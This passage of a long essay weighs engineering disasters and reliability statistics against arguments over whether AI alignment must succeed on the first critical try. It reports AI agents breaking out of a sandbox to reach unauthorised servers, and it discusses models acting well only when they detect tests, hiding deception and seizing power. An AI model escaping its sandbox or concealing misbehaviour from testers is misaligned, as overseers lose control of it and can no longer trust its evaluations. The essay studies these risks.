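The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) explains how inserting the reactor's control rods could speed up the reaction. Water absorbs neutrons better than graphite does. Each rod had a graphite section below its absorbing section to keep water out of the space the absorber left when operators withdrew it. When the rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out before the absorber could take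 its place, so the reaction in the lower part of the core could speed up for a few seconds. The rods were also slow, taking 18 seconds to go all the way in.

Boiling made the danger worse. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than liquid water, so in the reactor's condition that night, more steam meant more power, which made more steam. The operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps. The pumps slowed with the turbine, so less water flowed through the core and more of it boiled.

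The designers knew about the rods' effect because tests in late 1983 had revealed it at two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other the very reactor that later exploded. The chief designer proposed limiting how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but nobody imposed the limit. Apparently, many people thought the dangerous conditions would never occur. A Soviet commission found that specialists had also recommended a faster shutdown system in 1976, after an accident at a similar reactor in Leningrad. Officials blamed that accident on a manufacturing defect, and nobody told the operators of other plants the real cause.

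Chernobyl's operators were supposed to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core. A later calculation put the number just before the accident at eight. The operators probably didn't know this, because the computer that tracked the number was about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes to update it and became unreliable during the test. According to Nuclear Engineering International, staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere thought the limit was there to help them balance power across the core. They didn't know that with too few rods in the core, boiling could increase the power much more sharply.

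Soviet officials initially blamed the operators for the Chernobyl accident, and the IAEA's advisers found that account plausible in 1986. By 1992 the advisers put much more weight on the reactor's design. They still criticised the operators for changing the test on the spot and running it at 200 megawatts when they could not restore the planned 700. They also accepted that nobody may ever know whether the control rods finally triggered the accident.

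Chernobyl is a poor example of expert review failing, because the reactor had received so little. The IAEA judged that independent reviewers would surely have discovered the design flaws, but the Soviet Union had no regulator independent enough to insist on corrections. Within six weeks of the explosion, officials had announced the main technical changes needed to make the other reactors safer. The Soviet commission took this as evidence that the designers had understood the problems before the accident.

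### Challenger: the objection that NASA overruled

NASA did have an elaborate review system, so Challenger is a better test of what review can achieve. The space shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Two rubber seals called O-rings had failed to stop hot gas from escaping through a joint in one of its booster rockets.

Engineers first found an eroded O-ring after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. The second ring in each joint was meant to be a backup, but in 1982 NASA accepted that it might not seal if the first one failed. The agency reclassified the joint as a single point of failure and kept flying. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, later found that cold rubber was slow to spring back into shape. One of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly, warned in a July 1985 memo that a failure could cost lives.

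On the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers expected the O-rings to be at about −2°C. They recommended against launching below 12°C, the temperature on the coldest previous flight, when gas had leaked past the seals more badly than ever before. NASA's booster managers objected that gas had also leaked on a flight at 24°C, so the evidence against cold was inconclusive. When Thiokol's managers discussed this among themselves, one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company then withdrew its objection. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, the officials who gave final approval never heard about the objection.

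The commission's report (1986) showed that the evidence was stronger than it had looked that night. The flights with damage included both low and high temperatures, but counting the undamaged flights as well showed that damage was much more common in the cold. All four flights with O-rings at 17°C or colder had heat damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 19°C or warmer. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300. The engineers were right, but they hadn't shown their best evidence to the people they needed to persuade.

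The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster. Working engineers said roughly 1 in 100, and managers said 1 in 100,000. In his appendix to the report, he noted that at the managers' rate NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, compared with 1.35 expected losses at the engineers' rate and 0.00135 at the managers'.

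### Ignorance, unheard warnings and harmful safeguards

The experts did not know about the lithium reaction at Castle Bravo or the timing fault in the Therac-25. More reviewers with the same beliefs might not have found either, although a wide safety margin or a hardware interlock could have protected people. Ignorance is the cause that best fits the pessimistic argument, because a superintelligence could do things that no reviewer has thought of.

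Unheeded warnings were more important at AECL, in the Soviet reactor programme and at NASA. Somebody had relevant evidence but lacked the authority to act on it, or could not persuade the people with that authority. More technical expertise would not have solved this problem. This is also little reason for optimism about AI, because AI developers work in companies with schedules and managers too.

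At Chernobyl, a safeguard added a hazard, and milder versions of this occurred elsewhere. Thiokol and NASA tolerated damage to the first O-ring partly because there was a second, and AECL's supposed repair led a hospital to stop suspecting its Therac-25. A safeguard can therefore make a system more dangerous even when it works, if people trust it enough to take greater risks.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

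The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, a small fault can combine with others in ways that operators neither expect nor understand. In a tightly coupled system, each event quickly causes the next, with little time or slack for anyone to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so confusion in one department seldom harms another, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow thought a nuclear plant had both properties, and he called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built.

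He also thought that managers of such systems face contradictory demands, because complexity requires people on the spot to be free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control. Adding safety devices may not help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

Chernobyl's designers had observed the dangerous effect of the control rods more than two years before the accident, even though the accident seems to fit this description well. Perrow later accepted that neither Chernobyl nor Challenger was a normal accident in his sense. His theory explains why foresight sometimes fails, but it explains less about why people ignore dangers they have already foreseen.

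In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Engineers at first treated O-ring erosion as a deviation from the design. They analysed it and decided the risk was acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. When it came back safely, they began to treat that level of damage as normal, and slightly worse damage then seemed a small step. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Each decision looked reasonable to those making it, so another review by the same people under the same rules would probably have reached the same result.

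A rival school, which included Todd La Porte and Karl Weick, studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control that seemed to avoid disaster despite doing dangerous work. They called these high-reliability organisations. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises the habits Weick identified, which include constant training, backups and a culture that encourages people to look for trouble. These organisations also meet Perrow's contradictory demands by setting goals and standards centrally but letting people on the spot make urgent decisions.

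The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two schools against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of near misses, even though the weapons should have been a strong case for high reliability. The military had money, discipline and many layers of protection, and no bomb had ever exploded by accident. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at a bear on a fence, mistaking it for an intruder. His sabotage alarm set off the wrong signal at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots of nuclear-armed interceptors prepared to take off before an officer in a car stopped them.

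In 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. It had been circling there to check that the base's early-warning radar was still intact. The flight was a backup against a false alarm, but it also created a new way for one to happen. Sagan pointed out that if the plane had hit the radar and a bomb had exploded, American commanders could easily have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack.

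Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted this history better. La Porte objected in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that his school had never claimed such organisations were immune to accidents. The near misses are good evidence that backups can interact dangerously, but they do not show that a catastrophe was inevitable on any timescale that matters. A system with a 1 percent chance of a disastrous accident each year has about a 10 percent chance of at least one over ten years and a 63 percent chance over a century, so whether people call it safe depends partly on how long they need it to last.

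Williams and Yampolskiy say that Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two schools by considering how organisations change over time. A careful organisation may be highly reliable at first, but its good record makes people complacent, and their daily practice drifts from the written procedures. This may do no harm until an emergency requires close coordination, which the organisation can no longer manage. On this view, the two schools may be describing the same organisation at different stages.

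### What accident theory says about AI

Williams and Yampolskiy apply these theories to AI by looking at the whole system around a model, including its operators and the other machines it affects. They expect AI to make normal accidents more common because it adds complexity that operators cannot easily follow. They judged that only eight of 92 incidents in a public database of AI failures involved malicious intent. The database contains only what people notice and report, so the proportion is a rough guide at best.

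They are cautious about one popular safeguard, software that explains what an AI is doing. A plausible but wrong explanation could confuse operators further, as conflicting readings from two pressure gauges did at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979. They also warn that ordinary testing can miss rare failures. In one experiment they cite, researchers searched for the disturbances most likely to defeat a trained AI and found failures that random disturbances would almost never have revealed.

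Their 2021 assumption that AI could do harm only with the power people had put directly in its control has not held up well. In July 2026, agents that broke out of OpenAI's sandbox reached servers that nobody had given them access to. Accident theory mostly concerns parts that fail or interact by chance, so it offers much less help with a component that looks for a way around its safeguards.

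## Does the record of engineering failure tell us how AI will go?

People write about Viking 1, Chernobyl, Challenger and the other well-known cases because they ended badly. Suppose engineers complete 1,000 difficult projects and 20 fail. A writer could easily find eight striking disasters among them. If 500 had failed, the writer could tell the same eight stories, so a reader couldn't work out from them whether failure was rare or normal. This is selection bias, and the remedy is to count the successes too. Optimists are also prone to it when they cite the Moon landings, which weren't picked at random either.

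### Missions to Mars

Mars missions are a good place to start counting because pessimists take several of their examples from them. By late November 2026, space agencies had launched 49 missions to Mars or its moons. Two are still on their way, NASA's pair of small ESCAPADE probes and Japan's Martian Moons eXploration (MMX). MMX lifted off on 20 October, according to ESA's *MMX lifts off to Mars's moon Phobos* (2026). The table sorts the other 47 by outcome. A partial success is a mission that did only some of its work, for instance because it lost its lander but kept its orbiter.

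| Launched | Missions | Full success | Partial success | Complete loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1975 | 23 | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| 1988–1999 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 2001–2020 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 47 | 20 | 9 | 18 |

Overall, 38 percent of the missions were complete losses. If partial successes count as failures, the figure rises to 57 percent, close to the 60 percent that popular accounts often give. But agencies lost 17 of the 32 missions they launched before 2001, and only one of the 15 in the table's last period.

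The loss rate varied by operator as well as by date. The Soviet Union and Russia lost 12 of their 19 missions, while the United States lost five of 22 and none of the nine in the last period. NASA has landed nine of its ten Mars landers and rovers, not counting two small probes that crashed with Mars Polar Lander in 1999.

A pessimist can reasonably object that NASA's recent record is the wrong comparison, because the first superintelligence would be a first attempt. On their first attempts at Mars, the Soviet Union (1960), the United States (1964), Japan (1998) and China (2011) failed, while Europe (2003), India (2013) and the United Arab Emirates (2020) got a spacecraft into orbit. Four failures in seven is a rate of 57 percent, but with so few cases the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 18 to 90 percent. China's probe was also carried by a Russian spacecraft that never left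 Earth orbit, so its loss is weak evidence about Chinese engineering.

Premise 3, that expert projects of this kind often fail, therefore holds for early Mars missions but not for recent ones by experienced teams.

### New rockets and the Moon landings

The same pattern appears in the history of Ariane 5, the rocket that broke up on its first flight in 1996. It flew 117 times before it retired in 2023. The only other total failure was the first flight of a more powerful version, in 2002. Three flights left their cargo in the wrong orbit, and the other 112 succeeded. The overall rate of total failure is 1.7 percent, which greatly understates the risk to a satellite on the first flight.

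Japan's H3, the rocket that launched MMX, also failed on its first flight, in 2023. *Japan's audacious sample-return mission to the Mars moon Phobos* (2026) reports that it had failed twice in seven tries by December 2025. Engineers traced the second failure to the nose cone and went ahead with MMX. Other rockets succeeded on their first flights, including the Saturn V in 1967 and the space shuttle, which carried two astronauts, in 1981. We can't estimate how often first flights fail from a few famous rockets, but these examples do show that a mature rocket's record is a poor guide to its first launch.

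NASA tried to land people on the Moon seven times between 1969 and 1972 and succeeded six times, including the first. The exception was Apollo 13, whose crew got home alive after an oxygen tank exploded. Optimists can fairly cite Apollo 11 as an extremely hard project that worked the first time, but it came after many failures. NASA's first six Ranger probes to the Moon failed, and a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts in 1967. Two months before the landing, Apollo 10 rehearsed nearly everything except the last 15 kilometres of the descent. Apollo 11 is good evidence that people can get a first attempt right when they can practise most of it beforehand.

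### How reliable parts make an unreliable machine

Suppose a spacecraft has 1,000 parts, all of which must work, and each works 99.9 percent of the time. If the parts fail independently, the chance that they all work is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So a machine whose parts almost never fail will fail nearly two-thirds of the time. If engineers make each part 99.99 percent reliable, the machine works 90 percent of the time.

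Adding backups makes the system more reliable still. If every 99.9 percent part has an independent spare, both copies fail together only once in a million times (0.001 × 0.001), and all 1,000 pairs work 99.9 percent of the time. Two ordinary parts can therefore be much more reliable than one excellent part, as long as their failures are independent.

Now suppose that one failure in ten has a cause that disables both copies, such as a bad batch of metal. Each pair then fails about once in 10,000 times, and the machine's chance of success drops to 90 percent. That is still far better than 37 percent, but these common-cause failures have raised the machine's chance of failure from about 0.1 percent to nearly 10 percent.

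The James Webb Space Telescope shows that engineers can succeed even when a system has hundreds of single points of failure. Webb was too big for its Ariane 5 rocket, so it had to launch folded and open in space. It had 344 single points of failure, many of them in a tennis-court-sized sunshield whose design left no room for backups. In Many Worlds' *The Many Ways The James Webb Space Telescope Could Fail* (2021), NASA's science chief Thomas Zurbuchen said that a Mars landing has about a third as many. If each of the 344 had been 99.9 percent reliable, Webb would have had a 71 percent chance of success. It launched in December 2021 and unfolded fully.

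The James Webb Space Telescope used 178 release devices to hold its folded parts in place. In *Managing Risk for the James Webb Space Telescope Deployment Mechanisms*, Kalia, Evans and colleagues put the reliability of each device between 0.9994 and 0.9996. If failures were independent, the chance that all 178 would release was between 90 and 93 percent. The manufacturer had claimed a higher reliability, but its estimate used no data from tests or earlier use.

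The engineers made their own estimate by going through each step of each device's assembly and multiplying the probability that a worker would introduce a defect by the probability that every later inspection would miss it. For example, if a worker makes a mistake once in 100 times and each of two inspectors misses one mistake in ten, a defect gets through once in 10,000 times (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1). This again assumes that errors are independent, but two inspectors using the same wrong diagram might both approve the same bad part. Kalia and colleagues acknowledge that such calculations do not fully account for common-cause failures or for interactions between hardware and software, so the 90 to 93 percent is a rough guide to one part of the risk.

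Webb's builders made plenty of small mistakes. They damaged propulsion valves by cleaning them with the wrong solvent, and dozens of the sunshield's screws came loose in a vibration test. A 2018 review found that human error had cost the project $600 million and delayed it by 18 months. From 2019 the team's failure analysis also covered single causes that could make several parts fail, and NASA specialists witnessed and approved the most delicate steps. When a release device failed in testing that year, the manufacturer redesigned it. After the telescope reached the launch site, the team inspected it at about 600 points.

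Webb therefore supports half of premise 3. Small oversights were common, even on a $10 billion project with excellent engineers, but the engineers found them while the telescope was still on the ground. Webb is also only one success, and a project with a 60 percent chance of success will usually succeed too, so the outcome can't confirm the engineers' estimate.

### What a run of successes can prove

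Statisticians judge clean records with a shortcut called the rule of three. If something has worked n times without failing, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 0.05 when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A higher failure rate would have produced such a run less than 5 percent of the time.

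The space shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger. By the rule of three, this record could exclude only failure rates above about one in eight. To justify the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 from experience alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe flights. The nine American Mars missions without a loss are also weaker evidence than they look. The rule puts the upper limit on their failure rate at 33 percent, but it is crude for small numbers, and an exact calculation gives 28 percent.

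AI developers have an advantage here, because they can test a model a million times for much less than the cost of a rocket launch. If a dangerous behaviour never appears in those tests, its rate is below about three in a million. But people may then use the model a billion times, and a rate of three in a million would mean 3,000 failures. That might be tolerable if each failure is a rude answer, but not if one failure could prevent any further attempt.

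The rule also works only if the conditions of use resemble those of the trials. Ariane 4's alignment software had a good record, but it failed on Ariane 5, which flew a different path. Webb had this problem too. Northrop Grumman's *One shot to do the impossible* explains that no facility in the world was large enough to test the whole observatory in the conditions it would face. Engineers tested it in pieces and used physics to work out how the pieces would behave together in the cold and vacuum of space.

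The gap between trials and use can be worse with AI, because a capable model may be able to tell them apart. A valve can work in the laboratory and fail in space, but it can't detect that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, even a million clean tests show only that it rarely misbehaves in tests.

### Does AI need its own Newton?

Yudkowsky's best-known comparison between AI and rockets, the 2018 dialogue "The Rocket Alignment Problem", is about gaps in understanding rather than accidents. It is set in a world that has aircraft but has not discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Alfonso, a sceptic, assumes that a pilot can reach the Moon by pointing the craft at it and steering along the way. Beth's institute is working on a much simpler problem, how fast to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso sees no use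 in this because nobody plans to reach the Moon by cannon. Beth answers that anyone who understood how to reach the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it.

The cannonball stands for the abstract mathematics that Yudkowsky's institute was then doing. *Safety engineering target selection and alignment theory*, an earlier essay that makes the same comparison, proposes a similar benchmark for AI. If people could program a computer to reliably pursue a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible, they would have done a large share of alignment research. On this view, current methods fall short because people don't yet understand what they are trying to do, and more careful testing won't fix that.

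The dialogue explains well why research with no obvious use might matter. It is much weaker as an argument that alignment is hard, because readers already know about Newton's discoveries and so know in advance that Beth is right. Nobody knows whether alignment depends on a comparable discovery, and the dialogue would be just as persuasive if it didn't.

Engineers have also built many useful things before anyone had a theory to explain them. Steam engines were pumping water out of mines more than a century before Sadi Carnot began the science of thermodynamics in 1824. But early boilers exploded and killed people, and engineers improved them partly by studying the wreckage. Engineers can manage without a theory when they can recover from failures, so the steam engine is a comforting precedent only if we can recover from early failures of AI too.

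### Reasons AI may be harder

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue that controlling a superintelligence would be like the most difficult space missions, only harder. Adler's review of the book starts from the same comparison. A Mars lander's designers can only approximate the conditions it will meet, but they have precise engineering for reaching an unfamiliar place, and AI developers have no equivalent.

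NASA could count the Webb telescope's 344 single points of failure because engineers had designed every part, knew what it was for and could work out what would happen if it broke. Developers of a neural network choose only its general structure and training process. Training then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network performs well. Nobody can identify which weights must be right for the system to be safe, so there are no probabilities for individual parts to multiply into an estimate of its reliability.

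A network might also work against its own tests, which makes AI more like computer security than rocketry. Ordinary reliability figures are a poor guide when an intelligent attacker is looking for flaws. A lock with one weak point in 1,000 is 99.9 percent sound, but a burglar who finds the weak point will use it every time.

### Quintin Pope's case that AI may be easier

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5 percent, published a detailed reply to Yudkowsky in 2023. He thinks machine learning is so unlike rocketry and security that intuitions from either will mislead people.

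His first point is that neural networks tolerate changes that would wreck a rocket. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a network and lose little performance. They can train a model separately on several tasks, then add together the resulting changes to its weights to get a model that is good at several of them. Developers can often double a model's size without adjusting anything else and get a better model, whereas doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tanks without changing the rest of the design would probably make it explode.

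This is a strong objection to the idea that one misplaced number would doom an AI, as a few misplaced numbers doomed Viking 1. It is less convincing about mistakes in training. Robustness to random damage doesn't prevent a network from learning the wrong thing when the people grading its answers consistently reward it. If graders prefer persuasive answers to true ones, the network will learn to persuade. Pope advises against rewarding bad actions, but he admits that this isn't easy, partly because the reward often comes from another trained network, and nobody knows exactly what that network rewards.

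He also rejects the comparison with security. Attackers will study a defence that blocks 99 percent of new attacks and soon get through almost every time. But he thinks a training method that produces an AI with good values 99 percent of the time would very nearly solve the problem, because there is no attacker in the training process looking for ways to defeat it. He thinks it is best to avoid creating an adversary in the first place.

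Pope is right that training isn't an enemy, but 99 percent is less reassuring than he suggests. Suppose developers train 100 superintelligences, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of turning out hostile. The chance that all 100 turn out well is 37 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰), about the same as for the spacecraft with 1,000 parts. Whether a hostile system would cause a disaster depends on whether the good ones could restrain it. Pope accepts that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary. He wrote when the attacks on ChatGPT came from its users and the model mostly answered questions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found their own way out of a sandbox, so developers can no longer assume that all attacks will come from users.

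Pope's third argument is that developers can't draw AIs at random from the space of possible minds, which Yudkowsky has described as vast, with humans filling one tiny corner. Pope says developers use a few similar training methods and train AIs mostly on human writing, which is full of examples of people being helpful, keeping promises and arguing about ethics. Yudkowsky's test of alignment is whether people could get an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell without destroying the world as a side effect. Pope considers this a bad test because the training data include countless examples of ordinary human values but none of anyone copying a strawberry this way.

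Pope is probably right that this makes AI easier to align than a mind built with no human examples. But knowing about human values is different from having them. Pope makes a similar distinction in the same essay when he argues that a language model predicts text without wanting to, just as water runs downhill without wanting to. By that reasoning, a model could predict kind behaviour very well without being kind. Human writing has also become a smaller part of training since 2023, as companies have put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds.

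Yudkowsky and Pope also disagree about whether being wrong about a new technology usually means it will go worse than expected. Yudkowsky said in an interview that if you build a rocket for the first time and are wrong about something, you shouldn't expect the mistake to make it fly twice as high on half the fuel. Pope thinks this confuses the person building the rocket with the person predicting that nobody can build it, since outsiders often overestimate how hard a problem is. Someone who worried about the heat of re-entry before heat-resistant tiles were invented would have been right about the danger but too pessimistic about solving it. But engineers got those tiles by working on the heat problem, so the example supports doing safety research more than it supports expecting things to turn out fine.

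### What an analogy can establish

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers parables and analogies instead of evidence. The three are hardly neutral. They founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, and they begin by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. Their complaint is right in that analogies don't establish how likely a catastrophe is, but it is too sweeping if it means that analogies are worthless.

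An analogy can show that a certain kind of failure is possible. One Ariane 5 flight showed that two navigation units can fail together for the same reason, because both ran the same program on the same data. To apply the lesson elsewhere, people need to check whether the new case shares that feature. Suppose an AI company uses one copy of a model to monitor another. Although AI models differ from rockets in other ways, both copies have the same weights, so they may share a blind spot.

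Estimating the probability of failure requires a group of cases that are alike in more than one respect, and nobody has ever built a superintelligence. People can get a low estimate from Ariane 5's lifetime failure rate of 1.7 percent or a high one from the 57 percent failure rate for first attempts at Mars. Both numbers are accurate, but choosing between them means deciding whether AI developers will be more like an experienced launch team or a country on its first trip to another planet, which is what the two sides were already arguing about.

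Premise 4, that AI is no easier than these projects, is therefore unproven, and so is its opposite. Much of the evidence that AI is forgiving comes from systems too weak to do great harm, while the reasons to expect trouble apply most strongly to systems that nobody has been able to test. The Ariane 5 disaster is a good reason for the company in the example to check whether its monitor misses the same things as the model it watches, but it doesn't show how likely that is.

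## Must alignment work on the first attempt?

Engineers usually make a new technology safe by watching it fail, finding out why and trying again. According to premise 2 of the pessimistic argument, people could not do this with a misaligned superintelligence, because it could prevent the next attempt. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that some AI failures would be final, but they disagree about how much people can learn before risking one.

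### The first critical try

Yudkowsky gave the argument its best-known form in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster. In the edition published by his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he writes that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try" at running an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. Such an AI need not be all-powerful. One of his examples is a system that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks.

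His standard for success is low. He would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he would call alignment solved if anyone survived. He doesn't think alignment is impossible. If people could start again after every disaster, he expects they would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked. He thinks researchers with a textbook from that future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. In his view, most of the danger comes from having no second chance and not knowing which mistakes would be fatal.

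Developers train a model largely by grading its actions, and they can't grade an action that kills them. They have to train the system while its misbehaviour is still harmless and hope it still behaves well once it becomes dangerous. This is a severe case of distribution shift.

Yudkowsky also expects many alignment problems to appear late. One alignment problem is that an AI might deliberately look better behaved than it is. If this problem appears at a typical time, about half of all alignment problems will first appear after it, when AIs may already be deceiving their developers. He offers this as a guess made in ignorance, so "half" isn't a reliable estimate. But the argument explains why he is unimpressed when developers fix the problems they can see.

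Researchers could try to produce the late problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky agrees that this would help, but only if they foresee all the dangerous problems, create each one in a weaker system, and find solutions that still work in a stronger one. He calls this "possibly kinda hard".

### Before and After

In chapter 10 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI into two periods. In the first, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. In the second, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. They consider the move from the first period to the second the central difficulty of alignment. Because nobody knows when it will happen, they compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. The payout grows fivefold with every step up, but a climber who gets to the top sets off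 an explosion that nobody survives.

Yudkowsky says the argument doesn't require a sudden jump in capability, though readers often assume it does. Even if AI improves slowly and smoothly, there will be a first time when a misaligned system could defeat humanity, and everything people know about alignment by then will have come from systems that couldn't.

An online supplement to the book uses a colleague named Bob to illustrate the problem. Suppose you are thinking of making Bob the dictator of your country, and you test him by making him mock dictator of your town. He behaves well. But Bob had no army to intimidate parliament with, and the townspeople could have beaten him up and taken the job away, so you have learned only how he behaves when he can't get away with much.

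The supplement also considers a more ambitious test, in which researchers with a good enough theory of how an AI thinks might convince it that it had a chance to seize power, or predict from its internal workings what it would do. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the risk remains, because the theory could be wrong about how minds change as they become more capable, and researchers might discover the error only when a superintelligence has a real opportunity to seize power.

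The mock dictator example shows how a clean record can mislead. But it assumes a leap from running a small town for show to running a country, and people usually give someone power in steps, watching what the person does with each new responsibility. One of the main disputes is whether people will be able to give AI power in steps too.

### Four difficulties

Yudkowsky returned to the subject on 4 May 2026, frustrated that critics kept answering a different argument. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, he describes several difficulties that make a project prone to Murphy's law, the saying that anything that can go wrong will. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.)

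| Difficulty | Meaning | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccessibility | Nobody can reach the system to repair it | Viking 1 |
| Novelty | The conditions of use are unlike any earlier ones | Mars Observer |
| Ruin | A bad enough failure ends all further attempts | The fall of France in 1940 |
| Rapidity | Events move faster than people can learn from them | The German advance through the Ardennes |

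He thinks a clever remedy can counter one of these difficulties but can't remove it, just as wings keep an aeroplane up while gravity still pulls on it. Viking 1 could receive software updates, but when one of them broke the link with Earth, nobody could go to Mars to fix it.

His example of ruin is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France began building along its borders in 1929. The forts had underground railways and air conditioning, and he thinks they would easily have stopped a German attack in the First World War. France defended the Ardennes forest less heavily. Its planners expected a German army to need at least three days to get through, and more likely a week, which would leave time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans crossed faster than that, with aircraft protecting them from French bombers. France discovered that its plan was wrong but was defeated before it could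 correct it.

One commenter objected that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the purpose of the Maginot Line. Citing the military historian Bret Devereaux, the commenter explained that France built it to push a German attack into Belgium, where the French army could fight one decisive battle. The forts did this, but the army lost the battle. Yudkowsky's general point still holds, because France could not refight the campaign whichever part of the plan had failed. But he also mentions that French commanders had ignored war games suggesting that Germany might come through the Ardennes. That makes the defeat look more like the Challenger disaster, in which people with authority dismissed a warning, than like a danger nobody could have foreseen.

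Germany also had only one chance at its surprise attack, and the attack worked, so having a single try doesn't by itself make failure likely. It matters most when the task is also hard and the practice was unlike the real thing. France regained its independence four years later because it had outside allies, whereas humanity has none to rescue it from a superintelligence.

### Are small failures beside the point?

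Yudkowsky imagines French officials in 1929 rejecting a warning that they will get only one chance to fight the next war correctly. They protest that French and German soldiers will clash many times, and that France won't fall as soon as one of its soldiers is killed. Their mistake is a fallacy of composition, which means assuming that a whole has a property because its parts have it. France could not survive losing the war, even though it could survive losing any one clash.

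He also gives the example of a new shoe company, which can redesign its shoes many times but is finished when its money runs out. Similarly, developers may fix a thousand small faults in their AIs without showing that they could recover from the worst one. He gives a similar answer to people who hope that several superintelligences would restrain each other. This might work, but if it failed, nobody would be alive to try another arrangement.

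He is right that a project can be fatal even though most of its failures aren't. But survivable failures can still improve the odds of avoiding a fatal one. A shoe company that has tested 50 designs is more likely to survive than one that has tested none, although either can go bankrupt only once. Pointing out the fallacy therefore refutes the claim that alignment involves no critical try, but not the claim that people can prepare well enough to pass, which most of his serious critics are making.

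Another commenter asked whether "one shot" adds anything to the fact that extinction is permanent. An asteroid heading for Earth could kill everyone, but if people see it early, they may have time for several missions to deflect it, so they face a deadline rather than a critical try. If the only defence were a shield close to Earth, people couldn't test it until the asteroid arrived, so using it would be a critical try. Launching a misaligned superintelligence is more like relying on the shield, except that the launch itself creates the danger.

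In the same discussion, Kokotajlo distinguished "first" from "critical". A try is critical if failure would be unacceptable, while being a first is a matter of degree. The first rocket sent into orbit faced conditions that no earlier rocket had met. An eleventh flight to the space station in a capsule identical to the previous ten is hardly a first at all, even though a failure could kill the crew. The question for AI is whether the first dangerous system will be more like that first rocket or the eleventh flight.

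### What people can learn from failures they survive

In an early reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he accused Yudkowsky of sliding from that claim to a much stronger one, that people can learn nothing useful from experiments beforehand. The accusation is too strong, because Yudkowsky had written that people could gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. Still, most of Yudkowsky's list consists of reasons why that information won't be enough, so it is easy to see how readers got that impression.

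Christiano expected to learn a lot from ordinary research. Researchers can build small models that fail in instructive ways, and they can set standards they can't yet meet for understanding how a network works, then measure their progress. He also denied that developers would have to make alignment hold through a single jump from weak AI to superintelligence, because they keep training the system as its capability rises and can keep correcting it.

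He answered the worry about problems that appear late by arguing that researchers can study deception before it becomes deadly. If they never solve it, they will fail regardless of any other problems. If they do solve it, AIs will no longer hide the later problems, so researchers can study those too. Late problems therefore reduce the overall chance of success less than Yudkowsky's list suggests.

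This works only if researchers can tell when they have solved deception. Suppose a new training method makes all signs of deception disappear. It may have made the AI honest or taught it to hide better, and both would look the same in an ordinary test. Researchers who mistake better hiding for honesty will think they can see the later problems when they can't.

Christiano conceded that companies can build profitable AI products without solving alignment, so experience may not force them to solve it until it is too late. This makes the critical try more dangerous in practice. He thought it made the institutional problem "vastly harder" but had a much smaller effect on the scientific one. The engineering cases fit this distinction. Ariane 5's engineers, for example, knew how to run the test that would have saved the rocket but cancelled it.

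The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the related point in 2024 that people can still learn from failures that don't end humanity, which could include catching an AI trying to take over. That would be much more informative than a chatbot's rude answer because it would reveal the behaviour people fear.

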